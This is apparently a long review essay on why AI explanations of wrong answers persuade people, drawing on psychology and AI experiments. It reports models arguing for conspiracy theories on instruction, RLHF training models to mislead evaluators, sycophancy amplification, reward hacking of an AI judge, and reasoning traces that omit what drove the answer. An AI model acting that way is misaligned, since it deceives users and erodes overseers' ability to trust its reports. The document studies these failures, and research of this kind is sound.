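Afterwards, 53 per cent of participants said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The others rejected 56 per cent of their own arguments, including 66 per cent of those for wrong answers and 41 per cent of those for right ones.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave quick, intuitive answers to problems, then wrote an argument for each and could change their answer. On the problem that the researchers would later use to test them, participants changed 17 per cent of the wrong answers and 13 per cent of the right ones. This difference was small enough to be chance, so writing an argument had not helped them find their mistakes. The researchers then presented the same arguments as someone else's. Participants who didn't notice that the arguments were their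 own rejected 69 per cent of those for wrong answers and 43 per cent of those for right ones.

Listeners in these experiments could tell right answers from wrong ones, though not very well. In the first experiment, they accepted 59 per cent of the arguments for right answers and 34 per cent of those for wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, they would be correct about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

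Two features of the design make it hard to apply the result to AI explanations. People who had solved the manipulated problem were more likely to notice the switch, so the main analysis included fewer of them. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention. Participants also always judged an argument against an answer they believed was their own. Trouche and colleagues point out that people examine arguments less thoroughly when they agree with the conclusion. People who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own to defend, so they may judge its explanation less strictly than these participants did.

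Distrusting the source may not make people better judges of an argument either. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's standing to influence how much effort people put into understanding her reasons, but not what they conclude once they have done so. They compare this to a mathematical proof, which convinces a competent audience even if a scoundrel wrote it.

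### How explanations raise confidence

Explaining a claim can make it seem more likely, even without new evidence. In one experiment, people asked to explain why risk-takers make better firefighters became more confident that this was true than people who were not asked. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed such studies and argued that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and consider how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what else they look for, which puts alternatives at a disadvantage. The people in the studies he reviewed produced explanations or imagined scenarios themselves. But he thought any task that made people treat a hypothesis as true would have this effect, and following somebody else's explanation could be such a task.

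In the first experiment of *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023), 130 people read claims on five subjects, including the claim that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. Half of the people also read an explanation, which for the Black Death claim was that people stayed at home and the rich fled to the country. Average confidence in the claims was 70 out of 100 with an explanation and 59 without.

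In the second experiment, 52 people read the same claims in dialogues, where a character such as Dave made them. Explanations again raised confidence in the claims, from 51 to 62. They also raised ratings of the speaker's reliability, from 45 to 58, although the two groups' dialogues differed only in the explanation. The higher confidence may be justified, because a claim with a sensible mechanism behind it may really be more likely, and a speaker who can describe the mechanism probably knows more. Tešić and Hahn did not compare true claims with false ones, so it remains unclear whether the explanations helped people tell them apart. The results do show that checks on the source and the content can overlap. A listener counts the same evidence twice if she trusts Dave because of his explanation and then believes the explanation because she trusts him.

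Simple explanations may have an additional advantage because people tend to prefer a single cause. Lombrozo's participants showed this preference when they explained a patient's symptoms, and some who chose a single disease against the evidence later overestimated how common it was. The preference disappeared when the figures clearly favoured two causes. It may also depend on the kind of explanation. In 2017 Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues collected everyday explanations from Reddit and other websites, and found that people preferred those that mentioned more causes.

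People also overestimate how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked participants to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying. Rozenblit and Keil found the same drop in several groups, though it was smaller for facts, procedures and the plots of films. Later researchers found a similar drop when people tried to explain how political policies work. These studies tested what people thought they already knew rather than what they learned from an explanation they had just heard. But they suggest that feeling you understand an AI's explanation is poor evidence that you followed it, particularly if you haven't tried to reconstruct the steps.

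The best-known evidence that listeners accept empty reasons is also the weakest. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) asked 120 people who were about to use a photocopier to let someone else go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the person asking had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine.

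| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request when little is at stake, and consider the reason when more is at stake. But each percentage comes from only 15 to 25 people. For small favours, the difference was 14 people out of 15 agreeing instead of 9. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts that difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The contrast between small and large favours is even less certain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

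Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. In one of its studies, people at copying machines agreed less often when the person asking said she didn't want to wait than when she said she felt sick, so they must have considered the reason. Folkes had changed the wording and the conditions, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker conclusion than the popular one that any reason will do. The experiments were also about letting a stranger go first, which people may do without believing the stranger.

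### An AI that argues for either side

If listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones, an explainer should be able to convince them of the truth more easily than of a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory, and rated it again. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

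The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the fourth, the researchers used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
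| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when it argued for a theory as when it argued against it. Among the newer models in the table, Claude and Grok had a somewhat larger effect when they argued for the theory, and Gemini when it argued against. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to argue in favour, it mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

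Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. Arguments against a theory made them much less willing to post in its favour, while arguments for it had little effect on what they would post. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, since sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation.

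Participants gave little sign of noticing that a model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they had learned more from the supporting arguments. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they already found half believable.

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its misleading effect by about two thirds, with no detectable loss in its ability to argue against the theories. One reason for the reduction is that in about 15 per cent of conversations GPT-4o did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it while setting out the facts. When it did comply, its misleading effect was 64 per cent of standard GPT-4o's.

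Costello and colleagues found that 5.9 per cent of the claims the model made for the theories under this instruction were clearly false, down from 22.8 per cent. The model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points. Someone who can check only parts of an explanation may therefore confirm every fact in it and still accept a false conclusion.

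These experiments used only undecided people and models that were told to persuade them, so they don't show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. But they are strong evidence against relying on listeners to recognise a false case by the quality of its arguments.

### What keeps human explanations in check

When people listen to each other, they don't have to rely entirely on their own judgment of an argument, because the circumstances in which they talk give them other protections. Not all of these protections carry over to AI.

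Someone who misleads her colleagues may damage her reputation for years, because they remember and talk to each other. This gives speakers a reason to be accurate and listeners a record to consult. A chatbot's developer also has a reputation to lose, but this protects users less, because they often never find out that an answer was wrong, and one version's record may not apply to the next. A good reputation can also be undeserved. Sperber and colleagues note that people often accept a widespread reputation only because everyone else does. Published error rates for particular kinds of question would be a better guide, if the tests resembled what users ask.

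**Known interests.** Joan's customers can see that she wants to sell a print and allow for it. A chatbot earns no commission, but the company that runs it may have an interest in the answer, and users usually cannot see its instructions. Participants in Costello and colleagues' first two experiments rated the model near the middle of a scale from unbiased to biased, whichever side it was instructed to take. Companies could restore some of this protection by disclosing the instructions and any payments that affect an answer, though users would still have to read the disclosure and know how to interpret it.

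**Shared background.** Listeners have a rough idea of what other people know and where they go wrong. A person who can quote the populations of Brazil and South America can probably also work out two thirds of a number, so listeners naturally assume that she has done so. The same assumption is risky with a language model, because its strengths and weaknesses don't always go together as a person's do. The chat assistants that recommended walking to the car wash, for example, could write a well-organised list of reasons for doing so. A claim that contradicts what the reader knows is still just as suspicious when it comes from a machine. Experience with a particular model may also help people learn where it tends to fail.

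Follow-up questions can help users catch errors, and they are in some ways easier to ask of a chatbot, which will answer any number of them and which the user needn't worry about seeming rude or stupid to. But a person who has to explain something step by step may discover that she can't, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did, and her listener may notice her difficulty, whereas a language model can usually keep producing fluent text. Its answers also come from the same source as the original error, which is what misled the New York lawyers. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants could question the model throughout, and it still changed their minds. Follow-up questions are most useful when the user asks for something she can check elsewhere.

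**Institutions.** Courts let each side question the other's witnesses, and scientific journals send papers to other specialists before publishing them. Universities and professional bodies test people before certifying them as experts. An AI's answer in a private chat normally gets no similar check, although developers and outside evaluators test the models. Parts of these procedures could be rebuilt for AI, for example by having another system argue the opposite case. The reviewers would need to be independent of the model they review, because two copies of one model may have learned the same mistake. Sperber and colleagues point out that agreement is good evidence only when people reached the same view separately.

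After the model had argued for a conspiracy theory in their first experiment, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and the model corrected its false claims in a second conversation. Belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. However, the researchers knew which participants needed the correction, whereas someone using a chatbot alone would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

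## How language models come to explain wrong answers convincingly

The models that argued for conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments did so because the researchers told them to. A chatbot in ordinary use normally has no such instruction, so if it explains wrong answers convincingly, there must be another cause. Possible causes are the human text the model learned from, training that rewards answers people approve of, and asking for an explanation after the model has answered.

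### Learning from human text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. When people write about a choice, they usually give reasons for it but seldom record what caused it, often because they don't know. None of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers said they had picked a pair of stockings for its position. A model that learned from their answers would therefore follow "I chose this pair because" with something about quality, even if its own choices depended on position.

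This is an argument rather than a measured result, and it must apply better to some kinds of text than to others. A programmer's debugging notes, for example, do record how someone reached a result.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model tried to make programs run faster by changing the instructions to the compiler, the software that translates code for the processor. Each time, the model explained why the change should help. The changes helped in 72 per cent of cases, but the stated reason matched the measurements in only 41 per cent. In one case, the model predicted a gain from fewer cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program did become about 1 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly moved from 22.17 per cent. The model's explanation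 was wrong, though engineers often give the same one for such gains.

The pattern reversed when the model adjusted the training of a neural network and had direct measurements of progress. Its explanations then matched the measurements 90 per cent of the time, although only 60 per cent of its changes helped. So the model did more than repeat stock reasons when it had better information. But the two tasks differed in several ways, and some of the matches may be coincidences. The explanations were also about a computer's behaviour, not the model's own reasoning.

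### Training on human approval

After this first stage, developers train the model on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then train the first model to produce answers that get high predicted scores. If people mistake a well-argued wrong answer for a right one, this training rewards the model for producing such answers. The same result follows from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about incentives.

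*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computing students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

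The researchers trained the reading model using two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
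|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. The acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. The evaluators did not become lazier either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

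Training seems to have removed flaws that had helped people notice errors. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

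*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the code cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of examples too little text remained to answer the question. The reading model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model, which was given no passage, had no way to recognise one.

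Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, gave both models the full passage and had the reading model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 per cent in the original. When they restored the missing-text problem but kept the newer model, that model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human study. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team considers limited information realistic in human evaluation, but the 2024 paper does not mention these limits.

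People judged the answers, so the rise in accepted errors was real. But in the reading task, the model could rarely have determined the right answer, and the judge used to train it couldn't either. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in its title: RLHF can teach a model to be convincing when it can't work out the right answer. This criticism applies less to the programming result, although the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

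Later work explains how a small bias in people's approval can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Suppose that a model agrees in a share *p* of its replies before training and corrects the user in the rest, and that the reward model scores agreement *d* points higher than correction. In the standard idealised account of RLHF, the share after training is

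new share = p × e^(βd) ÷ (p × e^(βd) + 1 − p)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the model agrees 20 per cent of the time at first and *d* is 1, the share rises to 40 per cent when β is 1 and to 65 per cent when β is 2. If it agrees only 1 per cent of the time at first, the same training raises the share to about 3 or 7 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) So a model that reliably corrects false beliefs gives the bias little to work on.

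In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their mathematics covers any trait the reward favours, so it would also apply to a confident tone or an invented statistic if evaluators liked them.

A product used by the public has shown the same tendency. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic after an update in April 2025. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model called this incredibly powerful. Chandna and colleagues accept that training has produced misleading models in practice, but point out that the feedback in those cases came from users, not hired evaluators.

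AI judges can be exploited in the same way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics and let a weaker Gemini model decide which solutions to reward. The judge accepted more and more wrong solutions. The trained model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73 per cent and then fell, although its reward kept rising. A version rewarded for matching the known answers peaked at about 77 per cent.

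The judge stayed reliable for longer when a critic argued against each solution. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic also learned to persuade. Its objections grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured long texts. In both this study and Wen and colleagues', training produced persuasive errors when the judge could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and did much less harm when the reward depended on a correct answer.

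### Justifying an answer after the fact

A model can explain an answer it has already given without reconsidering whether the answer is right. A user who asks for an explanation is asking for reasons that support the answer, and a model that follows instructions will supply them. People in Evans and Wason's experiment similarly gave reasons for false solutions to a logic puzzle.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) picked a tempting wrong answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. They told GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct and not to admit that any other was possible. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. The right answer was "control", but ChatGPT defended "trouble", arguing that governments sometimes have too much trouble dealing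 with conflicts and other challenges. The researchers call such explanations "adversarially helpful" because they help the reader to believe something false.

Online workers rated how convincing each wrong answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, first without the explanation and then with it.

| Explainer | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
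| ChatGPT | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The averages in the first column range from 2.96 to 3.74, even though the workers had not yet seen any explanation and the explainer should have made no difference. That gap is bigger than the increase any explanation produced. GPT-4's explanations may have had more effect partly because its raters began with lower scores and had more room to raise them.

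Ajwani and colleagues had another model search the explanations for ten persuasive strategies. On common-sense questions, more than 70 per cent of the explanations stressed the wrong answer's advantages over the others, and over 60 per cent selected favourable facts or evidence. In a second task, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90 per cent of explanations reframed the question. For example, the sentence "two boys are throwing pebbles into water" follows from a longer description of the same scene. GPT-4 defended the answer "neutral", meaning that it neither follows nor conflicts, by arguing that the shorter sentence left out details such as the boys' clothes. This replaces the question of whether the sentence follows with the question of whether it is complete.

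Appeals to authority were rare, at 5 per cent or less. The explanations often sounded overconfident, but the researchers acknowledge their instructions may have caused this. They did not run the same search on explanations of right answers, but they expect it would find the same strategies. If so, readers couldn't use the strategies to spot an error.

The study shows that these models could defend wrong answers on request, but not how often they do so unprompted. A user who asks "why?" after a wrong answer creates a similar situation without meaning to, except that the model can withdraw the answer instead of defending it.

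### Whether explanations mention what influenced the answer

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, something else can settle the answer first. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always the first option, then asked a new question. The pattern made the models more likely to choose the first option even when it was wrong, and the models justified that choice step by step without mentioning the pattern.

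In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied a similar test to newer models trained to write long reasoning traces. They slipped hints about the answer into the questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace usually did not mention the hint.

These tests work only when the planted cues change a model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less and less with newer models, leaving fewer cases to examine. Planted cues are also unusual influences, so a model that fails to mention one may still describe its ordinary reasons accurately.

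Another common test is to remove the words an explanation cites as important and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model may still give the same answer from general knowledge, or change it because the altered text looks odd. Even a missing comma can change some answers. A model may also answer the same question differently when asked again, so one changed answer is weak evidence that an explanation was false.

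### Predicting a model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues test explanations without tricking the model. If an explanation shows how a model decides, reading it should help an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. The researchers asked 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families to judge cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to a second case that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. They made each prediction once with the explanation and once without it.

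The researchers express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In an invented example, if the observers were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the normalised gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the actual normalised gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent depending on the model, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Reasoning traces also helped.

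An explanation might help only because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. The researchers tested this by replacing the model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 2 to 4 points, for instance from 36 to 32 per cent for the GPT-5 models, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that another model could supply. The remaining advantage of a model's own explanation is modest evidence against Sarkar's assumption that a model has no access to its own processing when it explains itself. Some of this advantage may come from the model seeing its own reasoning trace, but the Gemma models, which do not write one, had a small advantage too.

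In the same test, all five observers made the wrong prediction for 6 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to say whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have expected it to continue again. Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6 per cent, and most on diabetes, with 43 per cent.

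Random variation in the answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. An observer who knew one Qwen model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a normalised gain of 78 per cent. With the model's explanations, the observers reached 36 per cent.

Explanations help people in this kind of test too. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed participants GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. One altered version asked whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car. Participants predicted more accurately when they saw GPT-4's explanation. Two AI judges also improved, the stronger by about 15 points and the weaker by about 30, though some of that gain may come from the judges guessing more often. It made little difference whether the model had written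 the explanation before or after answering.

The kind of explanation made a large difference in another experiment by the same researchers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth gave three small models questions about Wikipedia passages and had an AI judge predict the models' answers to other questions on the same passage. Explanations written after the answer improved the judge's predictions by 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning improved them by 18 to 24.

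Much of that advantage came from information about the passage contained in the reasoning. A Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The judge then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern one was founded.

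In this experiment, a plain template that named the sentence with the most influence on the answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as smoother prose, predictions improved by only about 2 points.

These results are good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how models behave. They are weaker evidence that explanations help people catch errors, because a model can be predictably wrong. For example, someone who reads that a chatbot recommends walking to the car wash because it is close can predict that it will recommend walking to another one nearby. The explanation passes the test because it helps the reader predict the chatbot's answer, even though both answers are wrong.

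### Fluent accounts of mistakes

A model can also explain an error after someone has pointed it out. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) studied such explanations in six models. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had written short answers about happiness for a college biology exam. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, while the oldest joked about ice hockey tickets. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and sex and say how confident they were. Lee then told the models who had written each answer and asked what had led them to their choices.

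| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 60% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence, yet its explanations were by far the most likely to mention the use of stereotypes, such as treating enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth. Lee concludes that how well a model explains its mistakes is a poor guide to how well it judges.

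That conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones mentioned stereotyping more often, even though they had fewer mistakes to explain. Lee also measured self-diagnosis only by counting a word, and used just three texts, whose styles went against expectations about age. Each session was separate, so the models could not use what they had said about one mistake to avoid the next. Still, the study gives a clear example of a model that describes its error well but judges poorly, which is enough reason not to treat a thoughtful apology as a sign of reliability.

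### Unfaithful, persuasive and deceptive explanations

Explanations can be unfaithful, persuasive or deceptive, and people often treat evidence of one of these properties as evidence of another. An explanation can be unfaithful without being persuasive, and vice versa. It is deceptive only if the explainer has information that a claim is false and gives the explanation to make people believe that claim.

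GPT-5.2's explanation that it was following a principle of not taking active measures was unfaithful, since the model abandoned that principle when the men and women changed places. But the researchers did not measure whether people found the explanation convincing, and the test does not show that the model had identified the role of sex in its choice and concealed it.

Ajwani and colleagues measured how persuasive the models' arguments were. An argument that governments have too much trouble does not describe how the model reached an answer, so it is neither faithful nor unfaithful to that process. The researchers told the models to argue for the wrong answer, so the experiment is poor evidence about whether models tend to deceive without being told to.

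Showing that a model was deceiving people would require evidence of what information it had when it wrote the explanation. Wen and colleagues looked for such evidence with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe to detect, almost perfectly, when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was doing so. But on wrong programs written by a model after ordinary RLHF, the new probe did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, in which case it was not deceiving anyone, or the probe may have missed the sign.

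The three faults also need different remedies. Rewarding correct answers made the wrong answers from Wen and colleagues' models less persuasive, but it would not by itself train a model to mention that the pedestrians' sex had influenced its choice.

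## Experiments on people judging AI answers with explanations

A convincing explanation of a wrong answer does harm only if it changes what people accept. Researchers have tested whether explanations do this by comparing different kinds with one another and with no explanation.

### Human-made and machine-made explanations

Few experiments have compared human explanations with machine ones. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) did so in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. They first asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages of text and justify their answers, either by highlighting words in the passage or by writing a short explanation. Of the 82 written explanations, 60 just copied or paraphrased the passage. Only six clarified something or ruled out a tempting alternative. For example, one question asked for the highest annual fee for day pupils at British public schools. The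 passage gave £21,000 for day pupils and £27,000 for boarders, and one participant justified the lower figure by pointing out that the higher one applied to boarders. Miller recommends this contrastive form, but participants rarely used it, perhaps because pointing to the right sentence was enough.

The machine-made explanations were for answers by BERT, an older language model that picks its answer from the passage. Two mathematical methods, integrated gradients and conservative LRP, scored how much each word had contributed to BERT's answer. The researchers highlighted the 15 words with the highest scores, since people had highlighted about that many. For written explanations, they asked ChatGPT to explain in a sentence or two why BERT's answer was correct.

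Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four of them wrong. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and the researchers told everyone that an AI had written it, so a preference for human authors could not affect the results. The human explanations of wrong answers came from people who had made mistakes themselves, so the explanations were probably sincere.

| Question set | Explanation | Answers judged correctly |
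|---|---|---|
| Highlights | None | 79.2% |
| Highlights | Human highlights | 71.9% |
| Highlights | Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| Highlights | Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Highlights | Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| Written | None | 72.5% |
| Written | Human explanation | 76.7% |
| Written | ChatGPT's explanation | 67.5% |
| Written | Supporting text from the passage | 67.5% |

None of the differences within either question set was statistically significant, and their direction was inconsistent. Human highlights did worse than integrated gradients, but human writing did better than ChatGPT's. Each condition had only 15 or 16 people, and Pafla and colleagues describe the study as underpowered. It could easily have missed a difference of ten points in either direction.

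Whether the answer was right mattered far more than who had explained it. Participants accepted 95 per cent of the right answers and 48 per cent of the wrong ones, even though they could see the passage. Asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death, BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and conservative LRP highlighted the words "posthumously declared". The passage does say that he was posthumously declared the founder of that dynasty, but the title he received was Khagan. A reader who checked only the highlighted words would have found support for the wrong answer.

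People found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, rating them 1.2 points higher on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients. Yet people were most accurate with integrated gradients. Pafla and colleagues speculate that puzzling highlights made people read the passage more carefully. People did take longer with integrated gradients, but the difference in accuracy may also be due to chance.

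Participants who trusted the AI more were less accurate (correlation −0.38), as were those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). The experiment's design explains some of this. Almost everyone accepted the right answers, so participants could score much better only by rejecting more of the wrong ones, which gave people who distrusted the AI an advantage. If the AI had been right 95 per cent of the time, the same distrust would have improved their scores little.

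An earlier experiment, in which people identified birds with an AI's help, was more favourable to human explanations. As Pafla and colleagues summarise it, Morrison and colleagues found that causal explanations written by people could reduce overreliance and improve decisions. But incorrect explanations made participants less accurate, especially those who knew little about birds, according to Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*

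### Explanations that raise acceptance

Before these comparisons, researchers already had reason to think that explanations mainly make people agree with the AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, re-examined studies that seemed to show explanations improving people's decisions. In nearly all of them, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent. People who saw the AI's answers and explanations reached 75 per cent. They improved by agreeing with a more accurate AI, and would have reached 87 per cent by copying all its answers.

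Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation from an AI or from human experts. In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But neither kind of explanation improved results significantly over showing only the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

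A pilot study with 150 people included an early version of the two-sided explanation. For each beer review, some participants saw highlights only on the words that supported the AI's verdict, while others also saw the words that supported the opposite verdict highlighted in another colour. Highlighting both sides made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, but it did not make them more accurate overall.

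According to Pafla and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found only nine suitable studies out of hundreds, and found that adding explanations to an AI's answers did not significantly improve people's decisions.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

Most of those explanations were highlights or scores. Palod and colleagues tested prose explanations like those chatbots now produce. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, so that participants would know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer themselves.

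The experiment had five conditions with 25 people in each. Everyone saw the problem and DeepSeek R1's answer. One group saw nothing else, and the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation in favor of the answer, or a two-sided explanation. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

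| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The researchers calculated accuracy separately, and for some conditions it differs by about a point from what the acceptance rates imply.)

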